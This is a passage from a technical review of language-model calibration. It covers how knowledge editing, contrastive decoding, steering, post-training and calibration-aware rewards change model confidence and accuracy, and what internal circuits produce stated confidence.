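Researchers have directly measured calibration after knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model without retraining it. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, edited ten models with three methods. ROME changes weights in an MLP layer that contributes strongly to the fact, MEND uses small extra networks to compute the weight changes, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. One edit, for example, was meant to make the model say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The researchers then asked for the fact in the original wording and in a paraphrase.

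The table shows ROME's results on paraphrased prompts from one of the two datasets. The confidences are calculated from the reported accuracies and gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after | Confidence minus accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% → 52.9% | 15.2% → 42.5% | −3.2 → −10.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% → 69.0% | 12.7% → 54.7% | −12.3 → −14.3 |
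| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% → 67.3% | 9.4% → 51.6% | −3.1 → −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8% → 37.9% | 16.3% → 35.8% | −1.5 → −2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21.6% → 40.3% | 32.0% → 43.3% | +10.4 → +3.0 |

Editing raised confidence in every row, but accuracy rose more. The three Llama base models ended up underconfident by 10 to 16 percentage points. This is the clearest support in this literature for raising confidence, since raising it by about that much would improve calibration on these questions. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop once the new answer is far enough ahead of the others, without bringing its probability up to its accuracy. The chat model was overconfident before editing, and the edit partly corrected this.

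Underconfidence causes practical problems. Hasegawa and colleagues describe a customer-service system that answers automatically above a probability threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person, so an underconfident model passes on questions it could have answered. In long reasoning, an underconfident model is also more likely to sample a wrong token at some step. A lower threshold would help with the first problem, and a lower temperature with the second.

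The result is narrow in scope. Accuracy before the edit means agreement with the true answer, but afterwards it means agreement with the inserted answer, because the inserted facts are false. Confidence is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so some of the shortfall may again be uncertainty about wording. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% before editing and 67.1% after ROME, which suggests that the score depends on the form of the answer as well as the model's knowledge.

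Raising the probability of one answer can also make a model overconfident when several answers are reasonable. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) edited models on common-sense questions for which they had the distribution of people's answers. They scored how closely the model's distribution matched people's, from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the most popular answer to each question gave acceptable answers to 98% of the edited questions but a match of only 0.48. Fine-tuning on the full distribution gave 100% and 0.81, and their own method, SoftEdit, gave 98% and 0.95. The three edits have nearly the same accuracy, but the first makes the model treat one of several good answers as nearly the only one.

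### Damage that accuracy and ECE miss

An edit can also weaken discrimination on unedited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 other facts. Each test gave the model passages that agreed or disagreed with its remembered answer and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other.

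With a cautious version of LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, accuracy on MMLU stayed at 62.75% and ECE rose only from 0.296 to 0.299. But Anand found that the error rate in the most confident quarter of the model's decisions about passages rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. He also averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, from answering only the most confident cases to answering all of them. This average rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of matched size.

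Rescaling the confidences afterwards could not repair the damage, because the measure depends only on their order. In a test where the model also received retrieved documents, some of them misleading, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The edit also did harm by a standard measure, almost tripling perplexity. Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though the edits still appeared completely successful.

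A thousand fact edits are a much larger intervention than switching off a few neurons, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of ablation. But they show that a developer needs to check discrimination on unrelated questions, even if accuracy and ECE look unchanged.

### Strengthening a fact given in the prompt

Models sometimes stick to a remembered answer when the prompt gives a different one. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call this stubborn knowledge and propose a decoding method, DeCK, to overcome it. The method runs the model with and without the new fact and scores each plausible next token by

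score = log P(token, with the fact) − γ log P(token, without the fact)

It therefore favours tokens that the new fact made more likely. A separate step first strengthens tokens related to the new fact.

In one example, the prompt states that the official language of France is English. Without that statement, the logit of "French" is 19.266 and that of "English" is 12.211, a gap of 7.055. With it, "French" falls to 17.578 and "English" rises to 17.062, so "French" still leads by 0.516. With γ at 0.2, the setting used in the experiments, the contrast adds 0.2 × 7.055 = 1.411 in favour of "English", which then leads by 0.895. The contrast therefore changes the answer even without the strengthening step, whereas rescaling does not.

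On a set of hard multi-step questions, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.3% to 45.7%, the 219% improvement that the paper highlights. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained much less, from 15.6% to 19.2%. Making the contrast too strong lowered accuracy. On the full question set, Llama-2-13B-chat scored 63.8% without the method, 84.6% with the contrast strength γ at 0.2, and 48.5% with γ at 0.5.

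As in the France example, the supplied facts were deliberately false, so higher accuracy means the model followed its instructions more closely, not that it knew more. The paper does not measure calibration. The method could help correct outdated knowledge if the supplied facts are reliable, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat errors from a false document.

### Contrasting layers

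DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two layers of a single run. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its rule. If q_L is the final distribution and q_ℓ the distribution read from a chosen earlier layer, the score of a token is

score = log (q_L / q_ℓ)

The method excludes tokens that the final layer considers implausible, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

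DoLa raises the scores of tokens whose probability rises in the later layers, on the assumption that facts emerge there. Lv and colleagues instead try to undo what the last layer does, so the two approaches can conflict. Suppose "Canberra" falls from 20% just before the last layer to 6% after it, while "not" rises from 10% to 46%. Contrasting these two points gives "Canberra" a score of −1.20 and "not" a score of 1.53, which suppresses "Canberra" further. Contrasting the final output with a much earlier layer, where "Canberra" has almost no probability, could favour it.

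*Steering off Course* (2025) notes that the original results covered only the first Llama family. In later tests on other models, most improvements were not significant, with Pythia as an exception. The probabilities of right and wrong tokens began to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer did little to separate them.

*PruneCD* (2025) found a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The early distribution had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final one. With about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the highest possible entropy is about 11.76, so the early distribution was almost uniform. Dividing the final probabilities by nearly constant values leaves them almost unchanged.

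*The Alignment Paradox* reports the kind of test that is missing for final-layer suppression. It applied 24 settings of a layer contrast to 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, and counted a setting as usable only if it kept at least 97% of the right answers. No setting gave a meaningful net gain. In Mistral-7B, a contrast with layer 20 corrected 11% of the errors but lost 8% of the right answers, so it gained six answers overall but missed the 97% requirement. A gentle contrast with the second-to-last layer corrected no errors and lost two right answers.

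There is less evidence on how decoding affects confidence. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) found that contrastive search gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, and attributes this to less repetition in the output. Despite its name, contrastive search penalizes repetition rather than contrasting layers. The result shows how well uncertainty ranks good and bad outputs, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

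### Steering towards truthful answers

Inference-time intervention (ITI), another method from 2023, steers the outputs of selected attention heads in directions associated with truthful answers. Miao and colleagues say its effect on factual correctness remains underexplored. They measured both accuracy and calibration for their own steering method, CORAL. On four test sets not used for training, it improved accuracy by 14% and ECE by 49% on average. Changing a model's probabilities can therefore improve accuracy and calibration together. But CORAL adjusts each option separately, so its results don't support always raising the probability of the favoured answer.

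Methods that strengthen a model's recall of facts can make it worse at using facts supplied in the prompt. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, ITI and TruthX, which edits the outputs of both attention and MLP blocks. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, then gave the models counterfactual statements and asked questions that depended on them. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat, with three worked examples in the counterfactual prompts.

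| Method | Ranks the best TruthfulQA answer first | Share of probability on true TruthfulQA answers | Answers correctly from supplied facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 60.8% | 52.3% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 73.9% | 26.7% |

DoLa raised the probability of true answers but ranked the best answer first less often. Lv and colleagues measured only the average probability, and by that measure this result would be an improvement.

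TruthX improved both measures of truthfulness but also reduced accuracy with supplied facts the most, by 61% in relative terms. (The paper gives the largest decline as 60.3%, 67.9% and 69.7% in different places.) When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 26.5% with TruthX and 82.5% without it. Bi and colleagues found that all the methods lowered the probability of supplied facts and raised that of remembered ones, compared with the unmodified model.

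The supplied facts in this test were false, and resisting false statements can be useful. But the same resistance would make a model answer from outdated knowledge even when given a current document. When Tighidet and colleagues removed entropy neurons, a few more answers copied the prompt instead. A developer who wants firmer factual answers therefore has to test the edited model with accurate documents, misleading documents and no document.

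## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Post-training changes a language model's confidence far more than switching off a few neurons does. Lv and colleagues found that the probability of right answers was much higher in the chat version of Llama-2-7B than in the base model, but they didn't measure the probability of wrong answers. Other researchers have compared confidence with accuracy before and after post-training, counting both right and wrong answers. Their results are the largest body of evidence on what happens when developers make a calibrated model more decisive.

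Developers usually post-train in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example conversations, using the same log loss as pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The assistant then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on such choices, without a separate reward model. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Of these methods, only supervised fine-tuning minimizes a proper loss.

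### Findings from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on several tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They also briefly tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

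If dividing the logits by 2.5 restores calibration, RLHF had roughly the effect of multiplying them by 2.5. This would raise a calibrated 70% probability for one of two options to 89%. It would not change the order of the options, so the model still had the information it needed for calibrated answers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that a single temperature cannot undo.

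OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same contrast in a much more capable model. It plotted accuracy against the probability GPT-4 gave each lettered option on part of MMLU. The report describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and says post-training hurt calibration significantly. But post-training made GPT-4 more truthful on another test, TruthfulQA, where it improved greatly on GPT-3.5 only after RLHF.

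### Six pairs of models in 2026

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format. They tested six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU. They gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, then repeated the test with the chat template, which divides the text into user and assistant turns.

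| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained with chat template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
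| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The Brier score got worse in all six pairs, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. It is right on 58% of the questions, and its ECE of 0.42 is about what a model would get if it were certain of every answer. (The paper says that it scored all four options of each question. For a model this certain, that would give an ECE of about 0.21, so the figures appear to cover only the favoured option.)

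### The same answer in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether post-trained models are more confident in an answer because it appears as their own. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then measured the model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, the percentage it stated, and its choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

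Models were more confident in an option when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn, by an average of 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points on the three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. Only one of the four options is right, so a consistent model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% for options in the user's turn and from 198% to 315% for options in the assistant's turn. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed the same bias, with confidence differing by 7.6 to 22.2 points.

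The researchers had supplied every option, so the models had no record of working out the answer to draw on. The prompts differed slightly in ways other than the option's position. For example, the question about percentages said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect. Even so, part of an assistant's confidence evidently depends on how the conversation presents an answer, not on the evidence for it. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduces this part without changing the network.

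### Other recent measurements

The effect of instruction tuning on calibration varies with the task and the measure. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration on many measures for multiple-choice questions, but improved it on some measures when the answers did not come from a short list of options.

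Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect standard training to keep degrading calibration until developers measure it. The developers' nine public reports mentioned earlier contain no calibration figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the newest assistants still have this problem.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

One proposed cause is a bias in the reward models used for RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models, where one response in each pair is better. They made two copies of each response, then added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was the worse of the pair. Reward models are usually trained on data with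 few stated confidences, so they have little opportunity to learn when high confidence is justified.

Verbal hedges can also lower the reward, as can expressions of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to hedged answers.

It is less clear how much this bias worsens calibration. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF training gave higher calibration error (ECE) than supervised fine-tuning alone. In their results, ECE rose on five of six datasets when Mistral-7B answered directly, but fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B. On GSM8K mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its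 average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Average confidence would then have risen from about 98.5% to 99.6%, and calibration would have improved only because accuracy rose.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias. One of their methods scores each response without its stated confidence and compares that score r with a running average r̄. If the model stated a confidence s between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

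r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

High confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, this method lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 compared with standard RLHF, and accuracy rose slightly from 76.4% to 77.0%. AUROC was nearly unchanged, at 0.584 compared with 0.582, so the method corrected the level of confidence without making it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model that fully maximized it would state only 0 or 1. The reward therefore does not guarantee the good calibration observed here.

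### Rewards that ignore probability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no reward model that could be biased, but it also encourages overconfidence. When a model samples its answers, its expected reward on a question equals the probability it gives to the right answer. This is the linear score described earlier, which rewards exaggerating the probability of the most likely answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 or 0 is not a proper scoring rule and that a model trained on it should be expected to become overconfident.

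*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. But several correct responses could share the probability without any loss of reward, so the reward does not require this concentration. It does penalize any probability left on wrong answers.

As Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, which made the problem worse. Because its confidence then varied so little, a confidence threshold would also have difficulty separating good answers from bad ones.

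### Concentration on one answer

Kadavath and colleagues attributed the poor calibration of their RLHF model to reinforcement learning's general tendency to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues that describes a similar effect called "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences can lead a model to neglect alternatives that might be right.

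A model whose answers are concentrated in this way may still be inconsistent. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, and averaging over several did not help much. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. An assistant can thus be nearly certain of one answer, and then of another when the user rephrases the question. Its probabilities for a single prompt would not reveal this uncertainty.

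Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident. Its log loss is a proper score, but that favours honest probabilities only on text like the training examples, and the test questions may differ. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence whichever dataset the developers had used. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, reduced the calibration error with negligible effect on accuracy. Later stages of training can worsen calibration more. In one family of Mistral-7B models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the DPO version was worse calibrated than both the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

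### Entropy neurons before and after

Post-training might make a model more confident by weakening its dampening components. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this change in entropy neurons, which lower confidence through the final normalization. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten whose output varied least across the token logits.

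The lists of entropy neurons for the base and post-trained models overlapped heavily, and the neurons on both lists had very similar ratios of weight size to variation across the logits. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between the models. Their evidence does make it unlikely that post-training deleted these neurons or replaced them with others.

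But the comparison covers the neurons' weights, not how strongly they activate on a given prompt. The neuron in the earlier example added a vector 1.73 times as long as the residual stream, which doubled the normalization's divisor. If post-training halved that neuron's activation, the divisor would grow by a factor of only 1.32. The factor would also be 1.32 if the activation stayed the same and the rest of the stream became twice as long. In both cases, the neuron would dampen confidence much less, even though its output weights would be unchanged.

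A direct test would run the base and post-trained versions of a model on the same prompts, record the activations, and ablate the ten neurons in each. If post-training had weakened the dampening, the ablation would raise the overall scale of the logits less in the post-trained model. The test should also include copy-suppressing heads and other dampening components, because these neurons are only one way a network can lower its confidence.

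Other results from the same study suggest that post-training changes confidence without reorganizing the model's factual knowledge. Du and colleagues copied activations from true statements into the processing of false ones to find where they affected the model's true-or-false judgment. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. Classifiers trained to recognize true statements from the base model's activations also worked about as well on the post-trained model as classifiers trained on that model. A rise in confidence after post-training is therefore poor evidence that the base model had been suppressing facts held in a separate store.

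### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the reward causes the overconfidence, changing the reward should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out to

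p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gets the most reward by giving its best answer and stating an honest confidence in it. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and stating 95% earns 0.43. The ordinary reward averages 0.70 in both cases.

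Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score because the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer stated at 0% would earn zero. Training on a calibration score alone has a similar problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that several earlier methods trained this way and treated accuracy as secondary.

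Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
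|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it stated about 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 percentage points. The improvement in AUROC matters more for hedging, because remapping the old confidences could not have produced it.

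The new reward lowered ECE much more than asking the model to reflect did. When the ordinarily trained model was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. However, its ECE on the other datasets was still high, at 0.21, so training on one kind of uncertainty carries over only partly to others.

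In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, accuracy was nearly the same with the Brier score (72.7%) as without it (72.9%), but ECE was lower with it (0.10) than without it (0.26). A version that began with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning had a slightly lower ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model states a confidence, and its response counts as an answer only if that confidence reaches a threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the formula above. A model trained this way learns to state a confidence that suits users with different tolerances for error.

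### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy than Damani and colleagues did. On a mathematics competition test, adding the Brier score to the reward improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B but noticeably lowered its accuracy compared with ordinary training. They prove that calibration and accuracy conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Lowering the average confidence then means making those responses less likely, which lowers accuracy.

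This does not contradict Damani and colleagues' formula, which describes the best possible policy, not how training approaches it. The conflict arises partly because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains, common training methods normally give every token of a response the same credit. A badly chosen confidence therefore also counts against the reasoning that came before it.

Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. They also compare the stated confidence partly with the success rate over a group of sampled answers, which is less noisy than the correctness of a single answer. Across five mathematics tests, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and was 4.3% more accurate than the combined reward. It lowered ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128.

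Later methods change which confidence the reward acts on. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) also trains a confidence that the model states before it reasons. It needs two training stages because these early estimates otherwise collapse to a few values.

All these methods train stated confidence, and a model can learn to state 60% while its token probabilities stay near 100%. A reward described in *Narrow Decision Models* acts on the probabilities themselves. The model samples one of several options, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability p that the model gave to that option. If options chosen at 95% are right 70% of the time, their average reward is −0.25, and training makes them less likely. The average reaches zero when probability and accuracy agree. Averaged over the model's choices, the training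 signal is

Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ ln p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (c_a − p_a)²

where c_a is 1 if option a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The right-hand side is half the downward slope of the Brier score, so this reward trains token probabilities on a proper score.

### The limits of the analogy

Post-training differs from removing a component because it changes weights throughout the network, teaches a new format and alters many of the answers, usually raising accuracy at the same time. Its effects on calibration therefore don't show how much harm a particular ablation would do. The closest match to an ablation is the RLHF model whose calibration Kadavath and colleagues repaired by adjusting a single temperature. Its main fault was close to a uniform sharpening of the logits, and removing an entropy neuron should have mostly the same effect.

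The comparison is more useful for deciding whether a model is underconfident. On MMLU, the six base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.10, so a large increase in confidence would probably make them overconfident. The post-trained versions were already overconfident. Qwen3 4B, for instance, answered 73% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of about 97%. Raising its confidence further could improve its calibration only if the edit also corrected a large share of its wrong answers.

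## Experiments on stated confidence and on saying "I don't know"

Users judge an assistant's certainty from wording such as "probably", a percentage, or "I don't know". A developer who removes a dampening component therefore needs to know whether this wording changes along with the model's probabilities. For components in the last layer, most of the answer can be worked out from the structure of a transformer, without an experiment.

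### What a last-layer component can reach

An attention head reads the residual streams of earlier positions as they enter the head's own layer. A last-layer neuron adds its output after that point, and no layer follows, so no attention head reads it. The output goes only into the final normalization and the unembedding at its own position, where it affects the prediction of one next token. A last-layer attention head's output also goes into the last MLP, but only at the same position.

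Suppose a developer ablates an entropy neuron while a model writes its answer, which raises the probability of "Canberra" from 70% to 95%. A system that withholds answers below a token probability of 90% would now show this one. If the model still answers "Canberra" and the user then asks how sure it is, its distribution over replies is the same as it would have been without the edit, because the ablation doesn't change any activation available to later positions.

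A permanent edit also acts while the model writes the reply. Suppose the model is stating a percentage and gives "80" a probability of 60%, "60" a probability of 30% and "30" a probability of 10%. Over many samples, its average stated confidence is 69%. Doubling the logits changes the three probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, which raises the average to 75%. This rise does not depend on the quality of the answer. If "30" had been the most probable number, the same edit would have lowered the average. At temperature 0, the model would state the most probable number with or without the edit.

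Removing a last-layer component can thus change stated confidence only by changing the tokens the model writes, either in the answer itself or in the wording of the reply. This doesn't hold for earlier layers. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, so last-layer heads at later positions can use its output. A component in the middle of the network can influence a later statement about certainty through many more layers.

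### Where stated confidence forms

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced this influence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the answer the model had given earlier, and a request to pick one of several confidence classes. The model might estimate its confidence only when it has to state it, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and store the estimate for later.

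The experiments suggest that the model stores a confidence estimate before stating it. The researchers computed directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence cases and added them to the residual stream at one position at a time. This shifted the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break just after the answer, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the stated confidence. The network's last layer is number 61, so the estimate is in place long before the layers where final-layer suppression occurs.

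To test whether the activations at the line break represent confidence and not just the content of the answer, the researchers moved them from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions of similar confidence did not consistently raise or lower it.

Changing activations at the token just before the answer had no more effect than changing them at a control position. The model chooses the first token of its answer at this position, so a dampening component also acts on that token's probability there. The null result goes beyond the architectural argument, which covers only the last layer, but it applies only to a single position and a fixed answer. A component that is also active at the line break could still affect the stored estimate.

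Blocking attention gave a rough measure of how much the stored estimate matters. With a short prompt, the researchers stopped the final colon from attending to the line break, and the stated number changed in up to about 21% of cases. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the number in about 10% of cases, the same as a control. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference, probably because the hundred or more tokens between it and the colon passed the information on. The stored estimate is therefore a main source of stated confidence in these tests, but probably not the only one.

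Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Yet average log probability and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71. Stated confidence could therefore still serve as a partly independent check after an edit that distorts token probabilities, provided the edit doesn't change the stored estimate.

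### A circuit that raises stated confidence

Some parts of a network raise stated confidence, and removing them makes a model sound less sure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had each model answer questions from MMLU and from two sets of short factual questions (PopQA and NQOpen), then state its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 99.

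For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and changed only the answer, replacing it with the correct one. They compared the two versions on a confidence score, which is the average logit of six high numbers (from 70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (from 0 to 30). On PopQA, changes in this score correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

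The search used only the wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered the score. A gradient method estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections in either model removed 74% to 79% of the confidence score on the two sets of short questions. In Qwen, those connections are less than 0.6% of the total. The most important components were largely the same across datasets and mostly lay in the middle and late layers.

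The last MLP of each network was among them. This is compatible with the architectural argument because the researchers measured its effect at the position just before the stated number, where it can directly raise the logits of high numbers. Editing a last-layer component can therefore raise or lower the confidence a model states by favouring some numbers over others, even though the component has no access to any later position.

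Zhao and colleagues used the same method to trace the circuit that retrieves the answer for Qwen on PopQA. The top ten components of each circuit included three in common out of 17 distinct components, an overlap of 0.18. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues examined eight models on five datasets. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, they argued that a model's actual uncertainty is located in largely the same parts that support factual answers. If both results hold, the parts that produce the stated number are mostly separate from the parts where the uncertainty arises. However, the two studies used different methods, and the overlap of 0.18 comes from one small model on one dataset.

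Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit responds to truth, by replacing Qwen's own wrong answers on PopQA with four kinds of text.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in confidence score | Top-ten components in common with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer under another name | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer of the same type | −7.71 | 10 |
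| Distractor of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

The score fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right or wrong. The circuit thus supports the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence in answers that appear in the assistant's turn, but that effect cannot explain the drop here, because all the replacements appeared there too.

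The choice of cases limits this conclusion. The search started from answers for which inserting the truth lowered confidence, so it was bound to find components that don't raise confidence in response to the truth. When the researchers ran it on cases where inserting the truth raised confidence, they found a different circuit with none of the same top ten components. Qwen's self-assessment as a whole therefore does respond to the truth, even if this part of it doesn't.

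### A low calibration error with little information

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components while the model was stating its confidence. They tried mean ablation, and steering that subtracted a multiple α of an overconfidence direction. The model had already given its answers, so accuracy could not change. These are the results for Llama on PopQA:

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
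|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
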